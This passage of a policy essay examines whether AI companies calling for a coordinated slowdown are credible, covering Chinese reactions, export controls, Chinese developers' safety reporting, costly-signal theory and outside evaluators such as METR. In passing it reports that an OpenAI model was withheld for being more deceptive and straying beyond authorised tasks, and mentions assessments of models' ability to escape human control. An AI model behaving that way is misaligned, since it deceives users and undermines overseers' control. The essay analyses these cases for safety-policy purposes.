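Qi's article also discusses American officials who opposed a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, and Bessent had stressed the need to stay ahead. Both were open about wanting to race, so their message matched their conduct. The Chinese experts still accused them, as they had accused Amodei, of trying to hold China back. If the experts had objected mainly to inconsistency, they should have criticised Johnson and Bessent less than Amodei.

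Nationality does not explain much either. Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI with the American government less than two weeks after the essay appeared. Xiao's complaint is about commercial interest, so it would apply less to an American university or a standards body.

A Chinese official could believe every warning in Amodei's essay and still reject an arrangement designed to leave China second. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power (ABC News).

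Anthropic had taken this position long before it asked for a slowdown, so Amodei did not add the restrictions to make the slowdown more palatable in Washington, though they may have had that effect. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Chhabra (2025) added that Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In a paper on the two countries' prospects in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

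When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how someone worried about racing could support export controls, he said the two "aren't really opposed" and that he feared the United States and China being equally matched. A country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety, while two evenly matched countries may each feel unable to. This is a coherent reason for Americans to slow down. But the lead that makes restraint easier for American companies also makes it harder for Chinese ones, because slowing down would keep them behind.

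Anthropic's condition for a full pause makes the problem worse. Fortune (2026) quoted the company in June as wanting well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" to agree to stop under the same conditions. In practice, Chinese developers would have to agree, and Anthropic is asking its government to deny those developers chips.

Public statements may hide the real reasons, and Global Times chooses which experts to quote. Beijing's response to the November sequel is a better test, because by then Anthropic had delayed a model but Amodei still favoured "holding the line on export controls". If that response is no warmer than the response to the first essay, chip controls are the more likely obstacle. A noticeably warmer response would suggest that continued building had mattered more than the September replies implied.

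### Would restraint by one company slow the field?

In June, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This is AI companies' standard answer to the charge that they should pause first.

How far this is true depends on two quantities: how far behind the next company is, and how much it depends on the leader. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous level of capability in twelve months, and its nearest rival is two months behind and equally fast. If the leader stops, the world reaches that level in fourteen months. The pause has bought two months. Now suppose the rival learns so much from the leader's models and published research that it works at four-fifths of its usual speed without them. Its fourteen months of work take seventeen and a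 half, and the pause has bought five and a half. (These numbers are invented.)

Chinese developers may depend heavily on American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models, partly by training on their outputs. China's commerce ministry calls such accusations groundless, and the committee has a political interest in the finding. But if the finding is right, a leading American company that kept its best model to itself would also slow its Chinese competitors.

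But the nearest rivals of a leading American laboratory are other American laboratories, which have their own chips, researchers and ideas. If OpenAI or Google is only a few months behind Anthropic, or ahead of it, a complete stop by Anthropic gains little time, so the companies are probably right on this narrow question.

Their argument is weaker when they treat a complete stop as the only kind of restraint. Amodei's own theory is that one company's example changes what others do. In the sequel he describes telling recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then "become much more interested". If other companies can pick up safety practices that way, they might also copy a six-week delay. Amodei could reply that rivals copy easy practices and ignore demanding ones, and the record so far fits that, since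 Altman offered evaluators access on the day he was asked. If so, the race to the top will not produce a slowdown by itself, however responsibly the leader behaves.

OpenAI, by contrast, has shown some restraint. In August it said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In late September, less than two weeks after Ma predicted that no company would slow down, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

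In doing this, OpenAI followed a norm it had urged on others, and it gave up a planned product while rivals were selling theirs. It was not quite a slowdown in Amodei's sense. A model that deceives its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, Ma's prediction was too strong, since two leading companies each held something back that autumn without any agreement between them.

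The penalty for restraint may be smaller than companies fear. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, after dipping below their issue price the week before. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of a law that Anthropic was already preparing to meet. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that the stock market makes restraint impossible. The longer-term penalty depends on whether customers leave, which will become clearer if Anthropic's next model is late and a competitor's is not.

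### Safety reports from Chinese developers

While Chinese officials and commentators were rejecting Amodei's appeal, several Chinese companies began to publish more about the safety of their models, though they started from a very low level. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

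The companies may have tested models privately, so the count measures reporting rather than caution. It also treats every release alike, though a small model from 2021 needed a safety report much less than a frontier model from 2026 does. Even so, a user looking for information about a model's dangers on its release day would nearly always have found none.

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes new safety measures that five Chinese AI companies took in the autumn. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Hy4. It included independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks. Zhipu reviewed the security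 of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages, and Alibaba added safeguards to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

These are a columnist's examples of progress, so they do not show how common such steps have become. They also differ in how much a company gives up. A report takes staff time, and an outside test could produce an embarrassing result. Moonshot went further by making its product worse at something some customers would pay for. No company on the list is reported to have delayed training a model or accepted a limit on how fast it improves its models.

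### Why they changed

The explanation most flattering to the American companies is that the Chinese ones copied them. The form of Tencent's report supports this, because American developers had published system cards for years and made them a routine part of major releases. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, accepting on paper a norm that British, Korean and American promoters had pressed on it directly.

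Yet copying would not show that a company can promote a norm while ignoring it. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly followed the safety-reporting norms they promote, since they publish system cards and let outsiders test their models, however imperfectly. They had barely begun to follow their own calls to slow down, and no Chinese company is known to have copied them in slowing down. This pattern is what we would expect if hypocrisy prevents a norm from spreading, but also if companies copy whatever burdens them least, because publishing a report is a much smaller burden than a delay. The two explanations cannot be distinguished until an American company keeps to a burdensome limit long enough for others to have a chance to copy it.

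The timing suggests that Amodei's September essay was not the cause of the staged release, at least in Zhipu's case. Qi's article of 16 September quotes JPMorgan describing GLM-5.3 as one of the summer's releases and free to download. Zhipu must therefore have planned its staged release before Amodei published the essay, but it may have done so after the warnings of June and July.

Domestic regulation fits the dates better. Chinese authorities were already building a safety benchmark for large models in July, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark addressed everyday problems such as leaked data and invented answers. In September, the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework dealt explicitly with loss of control, which the second had also covered. Officials have since announced plans for a law on the whole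 life cycle of AI. A company that expects to need officials' approval has reason to show early that it takes their concerns seriously. DeepSeek's choice of subject, escape from human control, closely matches the new framework.

This would also explain how officials could dismiss American warnings as fearmongering while Chinese companies acted on similar ones. Thorbecke suggests that the Communist Party has little incentive to let autonomous machines run out of control if they might threaten its hold on power. Party officials can therefore want controllable AI regardless of whether Amodei wants it too.

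Customer demand is a less convincing explanation. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already widely used across the American economy, and attributed this to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. Buyers adopted them when almost none came with a safety report. Buyers could start to value these reports, because the committee wants American organisations to find out which models they are running, and an 81-page report would help a bank or hospital that has to justify its choice. Commercial motives may explain Alibaba's decision better than safety does. The committee believes Chinese developers have started to make money from the popularity of their free models, and a company that wants to charge for its best model has to keep it closed.

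The remaining explanation is that the models have become more dangerous and their developers know it. An AI safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model is the hardest of the five to explain as publicity, although a company might also do this to avoid blame for a cyberattack.

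Real risk and domestic regulation probably explain most of the change, with American practice supplying the format. SemiAnalysis could help check this by repeating its count in a year and separating companies that sell mainly in China from those with many foreign customers. If both groups report more, the cause is more likely to be Chinese rules or the risks themselves. If only the exporters do, foreign buyers matter more than they now seem to. The reports' contents would also help, because a company worried about its own models would publish results that make it look bad, while one preparing for an inspection would test little beyond what the inspector will ask about.

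## What makes an inconsistent promoter more believable

A promoter that does not follow its own norm can still get others to adopt it by paying them, or because the norm benefits those who follow it anyway. In those cases, the last premise of the argument that inconsistent promotion fails, that nothing else makes up for the lost credibility, is false. The premise is harder to dismiss for limits on frontier AI, because the United States and China each want the other's restraint and neither can easily buy it. A promoter that does not yet practise such restraint has to convince its audience that it will.

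### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal, which are acts too burdensome for an insincere promoter to perform. Leaders "tie their hands" when they make a commitment that others, usually their own voters, will punish them for breaking. They "sink costs" when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

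Quek (2020) added two more kinds of costly signal in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Instalment costs are incurred later, whatever the promoter does in the meantime. Reducible costs are incurred at the outset, but the promoter can recover some of them by keeping its promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of signal | When the promoter pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example from AI |
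|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | None | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | It recovers part of the cost | Building models whose workings people can inspect |

The CSET study also counts Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude model as an instalment cost. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, and could not recover the lost time.

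In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that tying hands and sinking costs both worked on leaders as well as on the public. But how credible leaders found a signal depended on their outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The same American gesture could therefore convince some officials in Beijing but not others.

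That experiment concerned resolve, meaning whether a country would stand firm in a dispute. A government that is willing to fight loses nothing by making it harder to back down, because it never expects to do so. But a promoter trying to reassure a rival of its restraint normally has to give something up, even if it is honest.

### Why a free pledge changes nobody's mind

In the adoption model, the government thought that only 10 of the 40 promoters that asked for an exemption would comply. That put p, its estimate of the probability that the promoter would comply, at 0.25, below the 0.40 it needed to adopt the norm. Suppose all 40 can sign a pledge without giving anything up. They all sign, 10 because they mean it and the rest because it looks good. The government still expects only 10 of the 40 signatories to comply, so p stays at 0.25.

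Now suppose that the promoter can take an action that lowers its payoff by 6 units. Promoters that will comply care about the norm as well as their image, and gain 10 if the government adopts it. The others care only about their image and gain 4. Only the compliers gain enough to take the action, so p rises to 1 for any promoter that takes it. If the action lowered the payoff by 3, both types would take it, and if it lowered the payoff by 12, neither would, so in both cases the government would learn nothing about which promoters will comply.

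Real signals don't separate compliers from the others perfectly. If 9 of the 10 compliers perform the act and so do 6 of the other 30, p rises to 9/15, or 0.60, for those who perform it, and the government adopts the norm. Only 1 of the 25 promoters who decline would comply, so their p falls to 0.04. An act only has to be twice as common among compliers as among the others to raise p from 0.25 to 0.40.

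Spending a large sum of money is therefore not necessarily a costly signal. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic raised 81 times as much in its share sale. A company that didn't care about safety could make the same investment to improve relations with regulators. Letting evaluators look for broken promises is more informative, because it most harms a company that has broken some.

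### Changing the promoter's own conduct

An inconsistent promoter can gain credibility most directly by partly restraining itself. In the climate experiments, a speaker who had cut back was as credible as one with a spotless record. Anthropic has shown this kind of restraint by postponing its next Claude model by at least six weeks, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. At that rate, even if all its research had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have produced about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

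The audience also has to guess whether the company would have delayed anyway, for example because a data centre was not ready. A delay would be more convincing if the company announced its length in advance and kept to it after a rival released a better model.

A conditional commitment requires no sacrifice while nobody meets the condition, so on its own it resembles a pledge that never requires one. A stated trigger can make the commitment more believable, provided that everyone can see when it has been met. Congress's conditional ban on anti-satellite tests in 1985 had such a trigger, because a missile hitting a satellite is hard to hide. Triggers for AI are much less clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that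 those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

People can dispute even a numerical claim. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

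Companies under pressure to release a model will tend to decide that a borderline case falls short of their threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that they should honour a threshold even under that pressure, because that is what commitments are for, but accepts that they may relax a rule if they have good evidence. A promoter could remove some of the temptation by letting an outsider decide whether it has reached the threshold. A promoter that promises to pause if others "verifiably" pause can also always find the verification inadequate. Anthropic could fix this by publishing what evidence about its rivals would satisfy it.

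Admitting the gap is easier than closing it. The experiments on honest hypocrites suggest that promoters are more believable if they admit the same fault they criticise in others. But an insincere promoter can also admit something that critics have already proved, so an admission is more informative if it comes before anyone has found out. Admissions also become less informative with repetition, and a company that admits every year that it is racing, but keeps racing, eventually tells its audience nothing new.

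### Changing the request or the messenger

A promoter can limit what it asks of others to what it already does, as the United States did with its 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests. Anthropic did the same with embedded evaluators, and within hours OpenAI promised to match it. This removes the inconsistency, but it may also remove much of the norm, because a promoter's existing practices are likely to be the ones it finds convenient. No other country that had destroyed a satellite joined the American pledge.

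Someone with a better record could also make the case. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less from speed than company employees do. Evaluators could also do this if they stay independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models.

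In the adoption model, a trusted messenger can raise b, the audience's estimate of what it gains from following the norm regardless of what others do, but can do little to raise p, its estimate of how likely others are to follow the norm. A Chinese official who believes an independent scientist about the danger still has to judge whether American companies will hold back, which the scientist cannot guarantee.

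Reward and legal pressure work whether or not the audience believes the promoter. A law that also binds the promoter makes it more believable, because a company can't repeal a law the way it can drop a pledge. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea of tying one's own hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats to defend distant interests believable.

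Calling for such a law is a weaker signal than being bound by one, especially while the law looks unlikely to pass. The company's lobbying once a bill has a real chance of passing would be more informative. Legal pressure also has limited reach, since an American law cannot bind a Chinese laboratory that does no business in America.

The last remedy is to separate the safety request from measures that weaken its audience. Amodei has combined them. Mowshowitz lists three export-control bills that the November essay supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Since Chinese critics complained more about chips than about continued building, separating the two might help more than another six-week delay.

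Putting the two requests in separate documents would fool nobody while Washington pursued both. Washington would separate them more convincingly by naming the controls it would relax in return for limits it could verify. No American government has made that offer, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

### What outsiders can now verify

Several of these remedies depend on checking what a company or country does. METR's assessment shows how much a capable outsider can learn about one willing company. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

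Dated events were among the easiest facts to establish. Brinsa reports that METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. With similar records, an evaluator could check whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

Pace is much harder to measure. METR's main estimate from benchmarks was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In its overall judgement, METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. So if Anthropic promised to cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5, METR might not be able to tell whether it had. Promises to postpone a training run or wait a fixed number of days are easier to verify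 than promises to go more slowly.

The assessment also reveals a gap in the most popular proposal for checking limits between countries, which is to count chips and data centres. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. If METR is right, inspectors who monitored only Anthropic's training compute would have seen nothing unusual in a year when the company's progress doubled in speed.

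Chip counts would still help enforce a ban on very large training runs. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. These involve security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. But engineers had not yet built or stress-tested some of the technology.

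Governments that trust each other as little as Washington and Beijing do would need ways to check compliance that survive deliberate cheating. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce and publish their own evidence before they try to certify anyone's compliance.

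### Three offers

American companies and the two governments have made three offers that show how these points work in practice.

| Offer | Cost to the promoter | Who can check | What an insincere promoter would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Some risk to secrets and reputation | The evaluators; everyone else only through them | Refuse awkward requests and redact the results |
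| US-Chinese incident channel | Almost nothing until there is something embarrassing to report | The other government, if it hears of the incident elsewhere | Report small incidents and hide serious ones |
| Undefined statement on human control | Almost nothing | Nobody | Sign it and change nothing |

#### Evaluators inside a company

Anthropic now offers outside evaluators better terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal Anthropic report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not use it and redacted nothing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"), reports that under the arrangement announced in October, six METR evaluators have access like an employee's and Anthropic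 cannot veto their conclusions.

Such access matters because models can cause harm long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like this summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

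Anthropic has suffered some damage to its reputation. In May METR (2026) wrote of one of Anthropic's risk reports that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards. METR's November assessment led to news stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A company that cared only about looking consistent would not have risked that headline. However, the finding also supported Amodei's warnings, and investors learned from it, two weeks before the share sale, that Anthropic was improving its models unusually fast.

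The greater weakness is that outsiders cannot check the evaluators' work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the missing material but accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Anthropic could also decline individual requests from METR. An insincere company would want these same powers, so the audience cannot tell from the terms whether Anthropic is sincere.

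OpenAI's version is stricter in one respect and weaker in others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo, one of OpenAI's four assessors, as saying that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

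Both companies could make their offers more convincing without publishing their secrets. They could let a few cleared officials, perhaps from Britain's AI Security Institute, read the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the evaluators' conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that evaluations may have little effect unless they influence decisions. A company could demonstrate that influence by postponing a release because an evaluator objected.

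#### The incident channel

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Setting up the channel takes only a few officials' time from each government, so even an insincere government would willingly do it to learn about its rival's accidents.

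The channel provides credible evidence of a government's intentions only when that government uses it to report something embarrassing that the other side would not otherwise have discovered. One such report would be stronger evidence than the announcement was. The two sides could also make withholding reports riskier by agreeing on a list of incidents they must report and a deadline in hours. If a serious incident then became public through a company or a journalist, each government could check whether the other had reported it in time.

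#### The statement on human control

A public statement should tie the hands of whoever makes it, because they can be penalised for breaking it. CSET's examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements and votes in international bodies. But this works only if somebody can recognise a breach. Trump and Xi left "involved" undefined, so either government can always argue that a human was involved at some point, and neither expects to be penalised later. In the two-type example, both types of promoter would sign such a statement, so signing it would not help tell them apart.

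Definitions would cost little money and would not require either country to give up a weapon it admits to wanting. The governments could name the decisions that a person must take and set a minimum time for reviewing each target. Outsiders still could not inspect the software, but a leaked order or an officer's testimony could then prove a breach. A government that planned to automate those decisions would be reluctant to sign, so its signature would be some evidence that it had no such plan.

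### Does restraint reward rivals?

The main objection to costly signals is that sending them helps the promoter's competitors. If a careful company delays its model and a careless one takes its customers, the norm loses its best-placed supporter. Amodei makes a version of this argument about states in his November essay, where he writes that stopping or pausing development is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

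The objection applies only to signals that reduce capability, and many do not. A company could let an outsider judge whether a threshold has been met, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and define human control without weakening its models. These steps are informative because they make dishonesty more likely to be exposed, which is a much greater risk for a dishonest promoter than for an honest one.

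Openness can also help rivals. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, publishing the evidence would have worked against the slowdown that Amodei wants. But the excuse is convenient, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers. It is most plausible for evidence on how AI speeds up research, because a competitor could use the details to speed up its own. It is less plausible for evidence about whether safeguards work, since Cotra argues that companies should publish more of that so competitors can copy it.

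Signals that don't reduce the promoter's capability can persuade a rival that it will hold back if there is an agreement, but a norm that depends on reciprocity eventually requires the promoter to actually hold back. It can reduce the risk by doing so in stages. Anthropic could extend its 14-day wait to 30 days for its next model and promise to go to 60 if OpenAI and Google match it. If they refused, it would lose about two weeks. Quek's experiments suggest that a sacrifice small enough to be safe may also be too small to convince anyone, so the early steps would have to be ones that evaluators can confirm and that competitors can see are inconvenient.
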